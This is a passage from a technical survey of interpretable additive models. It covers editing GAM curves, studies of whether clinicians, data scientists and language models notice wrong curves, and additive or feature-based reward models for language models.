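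Choosing another model from the Rashomon set limits the loss of accuracy from the start. In a diabetes dataset, Zhong and colleagues wanted the blood-pressure curve to fall throughout, but it jumped up at around 60. Their program found a suitable alternative in 0.04 seconds, but computing the set takes several minutes. Users can also draw the curve they want. If it lies outside the set, the program returns the closest curve inside it. In this example, that curve still had a small jump.

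*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that having many good models to choose from lets people add requirements after seeing a model, which matters because experts often can't state them all in advance. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, still uses Zhong and colleagues' work as its example for GAMs.

### Editing by hand

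Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a program that lets people edit the curves of a GAM. The user can select part of a curve and flatten it, draw a straight line across it, make it monotonic or delete its effect. The program immediately recalculates accuracy for all cases, for the selected range or for a subgroup such as women. It also shows which other features are unusual among the affected people, and it records every edit so that users can explain or reverse it.

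A physician on the team used it to edit the sepsis model, which was trained on data from 26,564 children to predict whether a patient would receive treatment for sepsis. The predicted risk peaked at a temperature of about 96 degrees Fahrenheit (35.6 Celsius) and was lower at 95. The physician saw no medical reason for this and removed the peak. The predicted risk also dipped between 103 and 104 degrees, perhaps because doctors waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip so that the model wouldn't make these children look healthier than they were.

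The physician raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure, even though many of those readings were probably measurement errors. The edit could cause more false alarms, but the physician considered a missed case of sepsis worse, so the edit reflects a value judgement as well as medical knowledge. Wang and colleagues would make different edits for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

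The team also edited the pneumonia model described earlier. They removed the apparent benefit of asthma, so the model predicted an average risk for asthmatic patients, although their true risk could be higher. The predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100, and the team raised it to match that of slightly younger patients. This change affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample and lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. An earlier paper, *GAM CHANGER* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), reports that two black-box models learned the same drop, which was harder to detect in them.

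Seven data scientists then tried the program on a model of loan repayment. They all gave it the highest rating for enjoyment, but they had volunteered through the online forum of a GAM library, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most. The study didn't test whether their edits improved the model.

Participants disagreed about what to edit. The model predicted that applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay than those with slightly more. Five participants found this reasonable because people without debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one of them because they thought the model shouldn't lower people's scores for having no debt. Another left the trend alone, and another wanted to ask a finance expert first. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

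### What a correction can cost

Hsiao and colleagues made larger changes to their earthquake model. For groundwater depth and the strength of shaking, they selected the parts of each curve that agreed with engineering knowledge and fitted a smooth monotonic curve to them. For distance to the nearest river, they drew a single step by hand. They also corrected the related pair terms by replacing the cells that differed most from what the new curves implied.

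| Measure on the test sites | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Precision is the share of predicted slides that happened, and recall is the share of actual slides that the model predicted. Hsiao and colleagues describe the loss in performance as 4 to 5 per cent and call it acceptable. That figure fits the drop in accuracy but understates the drop in AUC. The corrected model ranks a site that slid below one that didn't 20 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the correction.

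They defend the correction with a site 90 metres from the river that shook strongly but didn't slide. The original model predicted this correctly, but only because its pair term for distance and shaking treated strong shaking near a river as protective. The corrected model was wrong about the site, but the relationships it used agreed with physics, which could make it more reliable in places with different soil. They didn't test it on another earthquake, so there is no evidence yet that the correction improves predictions anywhere.

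### An edited reward needs a new policy

Editing a predictor changes the scores of cases in the edited range, but editing a reward also changes a policy's objective. This can affect patients whose current measurements are far from that range, because a policy may give a drug now based on the lactate level expected several hours later.

Deleting a curve that looks wrong can therefore do harm. In the earlier example with slopes of 2 for MAP and −1 for systolic pressure, a clinician would object to the falling systolic curve. But deleting it would leave only the MAP slope of 2, which doubles the reward for raising blood pressure. A policy trained on the edited reward would accept twice as much harm elsewhere for the same rise in pressure, and might give dangerously high doses.

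Refitting the other curves after the edit could correct the MAP slope, but it could also let a related feature, such as diastolic pressure, undo the edit. The clinician should therefore look at related curves together before and after refitting.

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of whether an edit is safe. Editing the pneumonia model's curve for patients over 100 barely affected its accuracy because the sample contained so few of them. A mistake in a reward model over an equally rare range of inputs could matter much more, because a policy trained on that reward may learn to reach that range often.

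After each edit, the researchers should train a new policy, if possible without CAIRL's imitation penalty, which could hide the edit's effect. They should compare the new policy's doses, and the states it is predicted to reach, with those of the old policy and the doctors. Clinicians should then review the cases in which the recommended treatment changed. Chang and colleagues want experts to be able to "audit and modify" the reward, but correcting the curves might not fix the high doses that CAIRL's policy recommended.

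### A corrected curve is no longer evidence

An unedited reward is an estimate of what the doctors wanted. Once someone forces the lactate curve to fall, its fall is not evidence of what the doctors wanted. The edited reward may be safer for training a policy, but it partly reflects the editor's goals. Researchers who want to study the doctors' goals and also train a policy on an edited reward should keep the original curves and report agreement with guidelines only from those.

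A limited constraint can leave some of the evidence intact. If the researchers require only that the curve never rise, the data still determine where it falls, so a sharp drop at a lactate of 2 would be some evidence that doctors care about that threshold. The drop would not be evidence of this if the researchers had put it there themselves.

Choosing a curve from the Rashomon set also weakens the evidence. The chosen curve shows that the records are compatible with the guideline, but other curves in the set may fit just as well and contradict the guideline.

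Researchers can still learn from how much a constraint worsens the model's fit. They could fit the model once with the lactate curve forced to fall and once with it forced to rise. If both versions fit equally well, researchers can't tell from the records which direction the doctors preferred. If the falling version fits much better, the records support the guideline. Koklev ran a related check by deliberately constraining features in the wrong direction. For a reward, the comparison would have to include the related curves, since the model could otherwise satisfy either constraint by moving the effect to another feature.

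## Do readers notice a wrong curve?

The case for additive rewards depends on someone noticing when a curve is wrong. Researchers have tested whether doctors, data scientists and language models notice, but they used models that predict outcomes such as death or income, not rewards. People mostly read the graphs correctly but are much less reliable at objecting when a curve is wrong.

### Twelve doctors and eight graphs

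In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested twelve doctors from the anaesthesiology and intensive-care department of a German hospital. The researchers trained a GA2M on MIMIC-III, the database that CAIRL also used, to predict in-hospital death from the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay. They picked eight graphs from the model's 34 curves and 34 surfaces, four that followed medical knowledge and four that contradicted it. The model had learned the contradictions from the data, without anyone planting them.

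After a ten-minute video, the doctors read values off each graph and judged whether statements about it were true, for example that a respiratory rate of 35 carries a lower risk than a rate of 30. They got 91 per cent of the readings and 83 per cent of the statements right; guessing would get 50 per cent of the statements right. Specialists did better than residents on both tasks. The typical doctor felt "certain" of having understood.

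The doctors then decided whether each graph should stay in the model, and they hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.01. If they had tended to accept 80 per cent of the sound graphs and 20 per cent of the contradictory ones, alpha would have been around 0.36. An alpha of 0.01 would be expected if those rates were 55 and 45 per cent. The upper end of the confidence interval, 0.10, corresponds to rates of only 66 and 34 per cent.

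Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement among the doctors. They think some doctors kept most graphs and would have treated the predictions with caution, while others kept only those that matched their medical knowledge. If so, the doctors may have seen the contradictions but disagreed about whether they mattered. The researchers also had trouble deciding whether some graphs followed medical knowledge, especially when a surface showed only a weak effect.

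### Data scientists and a false spike

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists would notice errors planted in the data. The researchers used American census records from 1994 and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. For 10 per cent of the high earners, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average. Analysts often fill in missing values with the average, and here it produced a false spike at 38 in the age curve.

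Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and the model, six using a GAM and five using SHAP graphs of a black-box model. The researchers asked each participant directly about the relationship between age and income, and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing the problem. Four noticed. On average, the participants found 2.5 of six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the graphs at 5.6 out of 7. One GAM user said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

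More readers would help, but perhaps not enough. If each had a 4 in 11 chance of noticing the spike, three working independently would all miss it about 26 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because an error that one reader can explain away will often seem plausible to the others.

Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. Those shown GAM graphs answered questions about them more accurately and with less effort than those shown SHAP graphs. But across both groups, only 1.9 per cent could accurately describe what the score axis of the single-feature graphs measured. About half the participants received explanations with scrambled feature names, so the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, particularly if they used the GAM, but rated it about as ready for deployment as the others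 did. The scrambling changed the feature rankings but not the curves, so this is only indirect evidence about how people read curves.

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) found in a later experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners that ready-made graphs can make people less accurate. Participants answered five multiple-choice questions about similar census data with the same false spike. One group had no interpretability tool and had to write code for most of the graphs they wanted.

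| Tool | People | Correct answers | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 59% | 19.7 |
| GAM graphs | 24 | 44% | 3.9 |
| Interactive dashboard for a GAM | 22 | 41% | 3.3 |

Groups with SHAP did about as badly as those with a GAM. The researchers attribute this to people with graphs settling for the first answer that looked good enough. The researchers had written some of the wrong answers to look right on the graphs, so part of the gap reflects the questions. Still, a clinician with 29 reward curves to approve would also be tempted to work quickly.

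These data scientists needed no special knowledge to question a spike at one age. A doctor has stronger expectations about lactate, which should make a wrong curve easier to notice. But experts don't always object. The intensivist who reviewed iAIRL's reward found a reason to accept an unexpectedly low blood-pressure cut-off.

### Would simpler surfaces help?

Some of the difficulty may lie in the graphs. The doctors in the study by Hegselmann and colleagues complained most often about surfaces with weak signals and about risks that fluctuated with small changes in a measurement. Koike's bivariate additive model (BAM) addresses both the shape of the surfaces and their number. Every term is a surface over two features, and in its basic form each surface is a Gaussian:

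$$f(z) = a\, \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-b)^{\top} C^{-1} (z-b)\right)$$

Here z is the pair of feature values, b is the centre of the hill, and a is its height, which is negative for a hollow. The matrix C sets the widths and the tilt. The full version also lets the hill be steeper on one side than the other, so eight numbers describe each surface: one height, two coordinates for the centre, one angle and four widths. The program selects the pairs during training, much as NodeGAM selects the feature for a tree. If it selects the same feature twice, the surface becomes an ordinary curve.

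One model predicts survival on the Titanic using only three surfaces. The first raises the score for women in first class, the second lowers it for adults in third class, and the third raises it for women travelling without a spouse or siblings. For one passenger, the surfaces contribute 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. Adding the constant of −0.010 gives a total of about −1.92, which corresponds to a 13 per cent chance of survival. Anyone who knows the history can judge whether each effect makes sense.

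Koike compared a BAM with 15 surfaces to other models on six datasets. The table includes results for an EBM (a GAM made of boosted trees) with and without pair terms. Lower error and higher AUC are better.

| Dataset | EBM, curves only | BAM | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices (error) | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.462 |
| Bike rentals (error) | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| Wine quality (error) | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.667 |
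| Titanic survival (AUC) | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| Income (AUC) | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.831 |

BAM did much better than the curves alone on bike rentals, where features interact strongly, and slightly worse on four of the other five datasets. On diabetes it was no better than logistic regression, which scored 0.825 with straight lines. Its advantage is that it can use fewer graphs than an EBM, which by default can add five surfaces per feature. For the 13 features of the bike data, an EBM could produce 13 curves and 65 surfaces. Accuracy generally rose as Koike added surfaces to the BAM, so a practitioner can decide how much extra accuracy justifies another graph.

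Koike didn't test whether people find errors more easily in these surfaces, and the existing evidence is mixed. Despite their complaints, the doctors in Münster judged statements about surfaces roughly as accurately as statements about curves. Some effects also remain spread over several graphs. Passenger class, for example, appears in two of the three Titanic surfaces, so a reader has to add those two to see its full effect.

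Simple shapes can also hide errors. A broad Gaussian would probably smooth over the false spike at age 38, removing the only visible sign that someone had filled in missing ages. The dip in the PF-ratio curve, which revealed a similar problem in intensive-care data, would probably disappear too.

### Curves as text

A language model can read many graphs without tiring, and the curves of an additive model are easy to give to it as text. An EBM's curves are step functions, so a list of intervals and values describes each one exactly. In a model of death from pneumonia, for instance, the age curve begins with −0.467 for ages 18 to 50.5 and ends with 0.503 for ages 88.5 to 106. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 such lists one at a time and then asked it to combine its notes. The whole model was too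 long for GPT-4 to read at once, but the curves don't depend on one another, so it could read them separately.

Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, measured how well this worked. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly, recognised 11 of 12 curves that only rise or only fall, and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. The older GPT-3.5 read only 3 of the 75 values correctly.

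They also tested GPT-4 on a few wrong curves. When they swapped the values for men and women in a Titanic model, GPT-4 described the swapped effect accurately and called it counterintuitive. When they turned all the curves of a flower-identification model upside down, it again described the curves as given, but only suggested further validation. GPT-4 had seen the original flower data in training, so it could have recognized that the curves were wrong.

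In the pneumonia model, GPT-4 found several patterns that deserved investigation, including a risk that fell at very high heart rates and impossible negative albumin values. It also listed as surprising that risk fell as blood pressure rose, though this is expected if low pressure is a sign of severe illness. GPT-3.5 produced five detailed "surprises" without having been given a model.

Lengerich and colleagues marked as correct a GPT-4 answer that treats the score on a single curve as the model's prediction, a mistake that was also common in the survey of data scientists. They had asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old. GPT-4 found the right value on the age curve, 0.29, and converted it into a 57 per cent probability of death. But 0.29 is only the contribution of age, and the calculation leaves out the model's constant. If the average patient had a 10 per cent risk, adding 0.29 to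 the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, the scale on which the model adds its curves) would raise that risk to about 13 per cent. A reader of reward curves could make a similar mistake by treating zero on a centred curve as neutral for the patient, when it only marks the average in the data.

### A blinded audit with planted flaws

Language models have improved enormously since then. In November 2026, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested GPT-6 Astra on models with known errors. They used 25 measurements from a large stroke trial to predict death, and death or dependency, within six months. For each outcome they trained a logistic regression, an EBM, a set of boosted trees and a neural network. They kept these eight models clean and made three flawed copies of each, with one flaw per copy:

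- The model predicts too low a risk for a subgroup, such as patients over 75 with a particular symptom.
- A known risk factor has the opposite effect.
- The risk jumps at a cut-off with no medical basis.

GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could only send invented patients to a model and receive the predictions, so it never saw a graph. It wasn't told that any model contained a planted flaw, although the prompt listed the three kinds of problem to look for.

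It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96 per cent). All three misses were on the same model, a logistic regression with the smallest of the reversed effects. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the flaw was the first problem on the list.

The rest of the list was less useful. Runs reported an average of ten problems on flawed models and 17 on clean ones. A program checked 1,089 of the reports against the models, and 60 per cent failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described real features that were too small to pass, such as a step in risk below the required size. About 15 per cent of the checkable reports described something that the program couldn't find in the model.

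A person who reads only the first reported problem would do well with a flawed model but could easily judge a clean one to be flawed. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. The first problem it reported passed the check in only 6 of those 21 runs, and in 11 the program found no trace of it.

A short script without a language model found all 24 flaws. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Liu and Yang wrote the script for these three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of known risk factors. But someone checking a reward against a guideline also has such a list. For a question like "does the reward fall as lactate rises?", a script is cheaper to run and more predictable than a language model. A language model is more useful for finding problems that nobody thought to list.

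GPT-6 Astra was also a poor judge of whether unexpected patterns were true. It listed 601 relationships in the clean models that weren't established risk factors, and 11 per cent of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent of random pairs of features. So when a curve contradicts a guideline, a language model's plausible explanation is weak evidence that the guideline is wrong.

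### Does the model still need to be additive?

The audit weakens one argument for additive models. If a language model can find a reversed risk factor by querying a neural network, people may not need to be able to read the network themselves.

For each model, GPT-6 Astra also wrote a formula that imitates the model's predictions. On average, these formulas reproduced 97.6 per cent of the variance in the models' outputs. An analyst fitted a nearly additive formula with 42 terms, including two interactions, which reproduced 95.9 per cent. However, the language model's formulas had a median of 128 terms, about 25 of them products of two features. A doctor could hardly check such a formula against medical knowledge, though a program can test it.

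The formulas were also less accurate for the neural networks, missing the true log-odds by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.09 for the EBMs and 0.01 for the logistic regressions. The graphs of an additive model have no such error. If the model were a reward, a policy could exploit whatever the formula left out. The black boxes also did not predict noticeably better in this trial, where all eight clean models had AUCs between 0.789 and 0.794.

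A disadvantage of the EBMs was that GPT-6 Astra reported 22.5 problems per run for them, against 4.1 for the neural networks and 1.5 for the logistic regressions, which used smooth curves. An EBM's staircase has many small steps, and GPT-6 Astra reported them one after another. CAIRL's reward curves are also made of trees, so they would probably produce similarly long lists. Liu and Yang suggest having a program check each claim before a person reads it. This would be easy with a learned reward, because anyone can calculate the reward for an invented patient without knowing what happened to real ones.

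### From predictors to rewards

Neither these studies nor the two that compared hypotension rewards with medical knowledge asked experts to find errors planted in a learned reward. The detection rates for predictors may not apply to learned rewards. Readers who doubt a risk curve can compare it with the records of who died, but when a reward curve looks odd, they can usually imagine why doctors might have wanted it.

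The most important errors in a learned reward may also be in different places from the steps that Liu and Yang planted, each of which changed the predictions for at least a fifth of the patients. A test with rewards would also have to include errors in ranges with hardly any patients, such as CAIRL's high reward for a heart rate of 20, where people and language models have the least data for spotting an error.

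## Can reward models for language models be additive?

An intensive-care record contains blood pressure and lactate before anyone builds a reward model. A language model's answer is only text. A program can count its words, but no instrument measures whether it is true or clear. Researchers who want an additive reward for answers therefore need other models to produce the features first:

$$r(x,y) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j\big(c_j(x,y)\big)$$

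Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and c_j is a score for one quality, such as truthfulness. Each curve f_j is as easy to plot as a lactate curve. However, a language model usually computes c_j, so the graph shows how much the truthfulness score contributes to the reward, but not what the score depends on.

### Ten judges and ten curves

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, built a reward of exactly this form:

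1. They took 2,000 prompts with answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers by many language models.
2. Ten judges scored each answer from 0 to 4. Each judge is a language model with a rubric for one quality: truthfulness, harmlessness, helpfulness, honesty about uncertainty, explanatory depth, instruction following, clarity, conciseness, logical consistency or creativity. The truthfulness rubric, for example, tells the judge to ignore tone and to give at most 0.9 to an answer with one false core claim.
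3. A large language model played 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a CEO, and gave overall scores from 0 to 10. These scores replaced human ratings. For each answer, the researchers used the score of one persona chosen at random.
4. They fitted a GAM with one smooth spline per judge to 80 per cent of the examples and tested it on the other 400.

R² is the share of the variance in the persona scores that a method explains.

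| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.578 |
| GAM | 0.575 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Mean of the ten judges, rescaled | 0.498 |
| Best single judge, rescaled | 0.353 |

The neural network could use interactions between the judges' scores, but they barely improved its fit. The paper describes the linear regression as taking the average of the ten scores as its input, so it learns only a slope and an offset. The GAM fits a separate curve to each of the ten scores, yet its R² is only 0.031 higher. It also did better with simpler and smoother splines, so its best curves were probably close to straight lines.

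That is less surprising than it would be in medicine, where body temperature, for example, needs a curve because both high and low values are bad. A rubric for conciseness already specifies what a good length is, so a higher score is meant to be better across its whole range. The judge applies the curve that a GAM would otherwise have to learn, so a reader can no longer see it.

Much of the unexplained variance comes from the labels. The GAM's inputs don't include which persona scored an answer, so it can't predict differences between personas. When Sprejer and colleagues averaged all 14 scores for each answer, the GAM's R² rose to 0.695 and the network's to 0.690. Separate models for single personas had R² values from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student. Mixing personas can also flatten a curve. If the professor likes long explanations and the child dislikes them, the curve for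 explanatory depth could be flat even though both care about it.

Sprejer and colleagues also tested badly calibrated judges by distorting their scores in five ways, such as making judges too strict or too generous, without changing how each judge ranked the answers. The R² of the plain mean fell by up to 40 per cent, while the GAM's stayed fairly stable. In principle, a GAM can undo such a distortion exactly. If a judge reports h(c) instead of c, and h is strictly increasing, replacing the curve f with f(h⁻¹(·)) gives the same reward as before. But the GAM has to learn the new curve from distorted scores, so if a provider updates the judge's underlying model after the fit, the old curve will receive scores that no longer mean the same thing.

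Faulty labels did more damage, and how much depended on the type of fault. R² stayed above 0.50 when 30 per cent of the personas had random errors of up to 3 points in their scores. It fell below 0.40 when half the personas scored consistently too high or too low, or avoided the ends of the scale.

### What a flat harmlessness curve reveals

Truthfulness, instruction following, clarity, conciseness and logical consistency mattered most in the GAM, and honesty, harmlessness and explanatory depth mattered least. Two of the researchers, Faustino and Avalos, wrote a post about an earlier version with eight personas and 10,000 answers. In it, Avalos reports that the reward rose steadily with the scores for relevance, reasoning and style, while the curves for harmlessness, privacy and bias were flat or went up and down.

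Additive models are supposed to expose this sort of problem. A policy trained on such a reward would gain little or nothing by avoiding harm. The problem doesn't show up in R², which was 0.56 for the earlier GAM and 0.57 for a neural network. The network may well have neglected harmlessness too, but nobody could have seen that in a graph.

The graph doesn't show why the curve is flat, though. The personas' preferences may not have depended on harm. UltraFeedback may contain too few harmful answers for the score to vary much. Or the truthfulness judge may already capture the effect, because its rubric gives the lowest scores to dangerous medical and legal misinformation, among other things. An analyst could count the answers with low harmlessness scores, then refit the GAM without the truthfulness judge and see whether the harmlessness curve becomes steeper.

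Sprejer and colleagues define a curve's importance as one minus its p-value, which makes this harder to judge. The p-value is the probability of getting a curve at least as far from flat as the one observed if the quality had no effect, so it reflects the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. Suppose one curve changes the reward by 0.2 points and has a p-value of 0.001, so its importance is 0.999. Another changes the reward by 4 points and has a p-value of practically zero, so its importance is practically 1. If harmful answers lose 5 points but only ten of them are in the data, and the p-value is 0.3, that curve has the largest effect but the lowest importance, 0.7. The difference between each curve's highest and lowest points would be more informative.

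The ranking stayed stable when the researchers repeated the fit 20 times with slightly different smoothing settings, but it could still change with a new sample of answers. It reflects one language model's predictions of what a professor or a CEO would like, so it can't show that people care little about harm. The personas and judges may also share the same biases. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and recommend checking the scores against a small set of human ratings.

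Even with a steep harmlessness curve, an additive reward would misjudge some answers, because harm changes the value of other qualities. If someone asks how to make a weapon, clear instructions are worse than muddled ones. Suppose a harmless answer is worth 2 if it is clear and 0 if it is not, while a harmful answer is worth −4 if it is clear and −1 if it is not. Clarity adds 2 to the value of a harmless answer and subtracts 3 from the value of a harmful one, and no sum of a clarity curve and a harmlessness curve can do both. The reward needs a pair term for clarity and harmlessness, as in a GA2M.

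### Named qualities with weights that depend on the prompt

An older design handles part of this problem by letting the weights change. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts separate ratings for named objectives such as honesty, verbosity and safety. A small *gating network* chooses how much each rating counts in the given context. With its 19 objectives, the reward is essentially

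$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} w_k(x)\, c_k(x,y)$$

For a single prompt, this is a linear reward. The gating network can give safety most of the weight when the user asks for a weapon, and give correctness more weight when the user asks for a proof. Two answers to the same prompt get the same weights, so a reader can see exactly which ratings made one score higher than the other. But no single graph shows how safety affects the reward, because its slope differs from prompt to prompt, and the gating network that sets the slope is itself a neural network.

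ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, had the best results on the RewardBench benchmark in 2024. It clearly outperformed GPT-4 used as a judge and came close to a reward model with 340 billion parameters.

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, use the same formula with ten concepts, but are more careful about whether the concepts mean what their names suggest. They object that some of ArmoRM's objectives are redundant, its ratings are unevenly spread across datasets, and nobody tested the individual scores. Their model gives each concept a range of likely values instead of a single score. GPT-4o supplied the training labels by comparing pairs of answers on each concept, such as coherence.

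Ten labels for every pair would be expensive, so the method selects the labels expected to reduce the model's uncertainty most. This improved the accuracy of the concept scores faster than choosing labels at random, but the accuracy of the predicted preferences stayed about the same. So two reward models can predict preferences equally well even if one has a "helpfulness" score that tracks helpfulness better. Preference accuracy is as poor a check on the features here as action matching was on the hospital curves. Concept accuracy is also limited because it only measures agreement with GPT-4o.

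### Features found inside the model

Instead of deciding on the qualities beforehand, researchers can look for features that a language model already uses. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that learns to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made one part of a reward model, SARM. The reward is

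$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i z_i$$

where z_i is the strength of feature i in the answer and w_i is its fixed weight. Training needs only ordinary preference pairs, with no ratings for separate qualities. Afterwards, GPT-4o reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it.

This additive form did not reduce accuracy. On RewardBench 2, SARM scored 73.6 with 4.3 billion parameters, while ArmoRM scored 66.5 and a strong conventional model about twice SARM's size scored 71.8. Replacing SARM's trained autoencoder with a random layer of equal size lowered its score to 68.4.

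It is less clear that people can understand the result. The largest version has 65,536 features, of which up to 192 are active in one answer. The feature descriptions can also mislead. GPT-4o described one feature with a positive weight as being about communication, privacy and ethics, and the paper labels it "Ethical considerations". But one of its three printed examples is a stock closing line that invites further questions. If the feature responds to such lines, SARM rewards polite endings that the label describes as ethical considerations. Another feature, labelled derogatory and offensive, responds to a mild joke about three foreigners in a bar. A reader who saw only the labels and the signs of the weights would approve both features.

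The fixed weights make editing simple. When the researchers multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, the rewards of good answers to safety prompts rose while the other rewards hardly changed. They didn't train a policy on the edited reward, so the effect on a language model's behaviour is unknown.

### Features from a judge's stated reasons

A judge's own explanations are another source of features. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) have a language model compare two texts at a time and describe how they differ. A second call to a language model groups the descriptions into shared features, and a statistical model estimates how each text scores on each feature. In a test on 200 artificial cover letters, the method found all 16 planted features that mattered for the job.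 GPT-5.4 found 13 when it read the letters all at once, though at less than a tenth of the cost.

To audit a judge, they ask it which of two essays is better and which qualities put the winner ahead. If S_ik is the score of essay i on quality k, the probability that the judge prefers essay i, shown first, to essay j is

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k (S_{ik} - S_{jk}) + \beta\Big)$$

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). This is the Bradley-Terry model with a correction β for judges that favour whichever essay comes first. A second equation uses the stated reasons. The further the winner is ahead on a quality, the more likely the judge is to mention it:

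$$P(k \text{ mentioned}) = \sigma(\text{winner's lead on } k + \gamma_k)$$

The constant γ_k allows for judges that mention some qualities out of habit.

Four judges from different companies each compared 2,000 pairs drawn from 100 essays by English learners. The total scores ranked the essays much as human graders had, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.92. For 100 persuasive essays, the correlations were 0.77 to 0.86. The judges mostly cited the same qualities but weighted them differently. On the persuasive essays, control of the main thesis counted about equally for all four, but sentence-level control counted more than twice as much for one judge as for another. An instructor could use these weights to choose a judge.

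Unlike a GAM, this model can't be used to test whether the judge's preferences are additive. A GAM's features are measured, so it fits badly if no sum of curves explains the outcome. This model has to estimate the feature scores, and any total can be split into scores that add up to it. Only the stated reasons determine the split, and they carry limited information. Using the estimated leads to predict which qualities a judge would mention reduced the error by 3 to 23 per cent, compared with using only how often it mentions each one.

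The stated reasons may also be wrong. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) tests explanations of why a reward model scored one answer above another. If the explanation is that the higher-scoring answer gives a concrete example, a language model adds an example to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its reward, and removes the example from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its reward. GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests 35 to 38 per cent of the time, depending on the reward model. The paper's own smaller models, trained on the results of such tests, reached 38 to 48 per cent. Some failures may be due to the rewriting, which can change more than intended, but plausible explanations are evidently much easier to produce than correct ones.

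The same kind of test would work for the ten judges. A researcher could rewrite an answer to make it clearer and check that the clarity score rises. If the truthfulness score also rises, the two curves aren't measuring separate things.

### Separate weights for each user

All the rewards so far assume that one set of weights serves everyone. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, give each user u a personal adjustment:

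$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V (\bar w + \delta_u)$$

Here e(x,y) is a list of 4,096 numbers from inside an existing reward model. Each column of V combines them into one feature, w̄ contains the weights that all users share, and δ_u is the adjustment for user u.

On real data, the adjustments made almost no difference. Eldagla and colleagues used the preferences of 200 people from the dataset Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Their reward predicted 67 per cent of new choices, against 64 per cent for the original reward model. Setting every δ_u to zero changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The method does work when users differ strongly. In an artificial population whose members often wanted opposite things, a user's own weights predicted 91 per cent of choices, against 52 per cent for a single shared set. Real users may differ less strongly,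 or in ways that the 4,096 numbers don't capture. Simulated personas, such as the 14 in the multi-judge study, may also exaggerate how much people disagree.

The columns of V look like features that a reader could name, but the data don't determine them. Take a reward with two columns, A and B, and a user with weights 2 and 1. Since

$$2A + 1B = 2(A+B) - 1B$$

the columns A + B and B give the same reward with weights 2 and −1. The user seems to like B in the first version and dislike it in the second. The same replacement works for every user at once, so no quantity of data can settle which version is right. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only the complete reward of a user or of the population.

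Even the complete reward is difficult to match to a named concept. A common method is to have a language model write texts with more and less of some quality, find the direction in which the texts' internal representations differ, and compare the reward with that direction. Eldagla and colleagues did this for six concepts, using two different language models to write the texts. On a scale from −1 to 1, the directions from the two models agreed by only 0.67 on average, although directions from two halves of one model's texts agreed by about 0.95. For "repetition", the agreement between the two models was −0.25, so the same reward could appear to favour or oppose repetition depending on which model wrote the texts.

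Eldagla and colleagues also found an error in the published code of LoRe, an earlier method for personal rewards. The code stored preferred answers as plain text but rejected ones as lists, which put brackets and quotation marks around them. A reward could then identify the rejected answer by its punctuation. Accuracy on new pairs fell from about 98 per cent to about 59 when they corrected the format. A curve for the number of square brackets would have revealed the error, but none of the 4,096 numbers has a readable label like that.

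### A sum can be exact and still mislead

The score of an ordinary reward model is already a sum, in a sense. A typical language model has layers that each add something to a running list of numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of the final list. The reward therefore splits exactly into one term for each part of the network:

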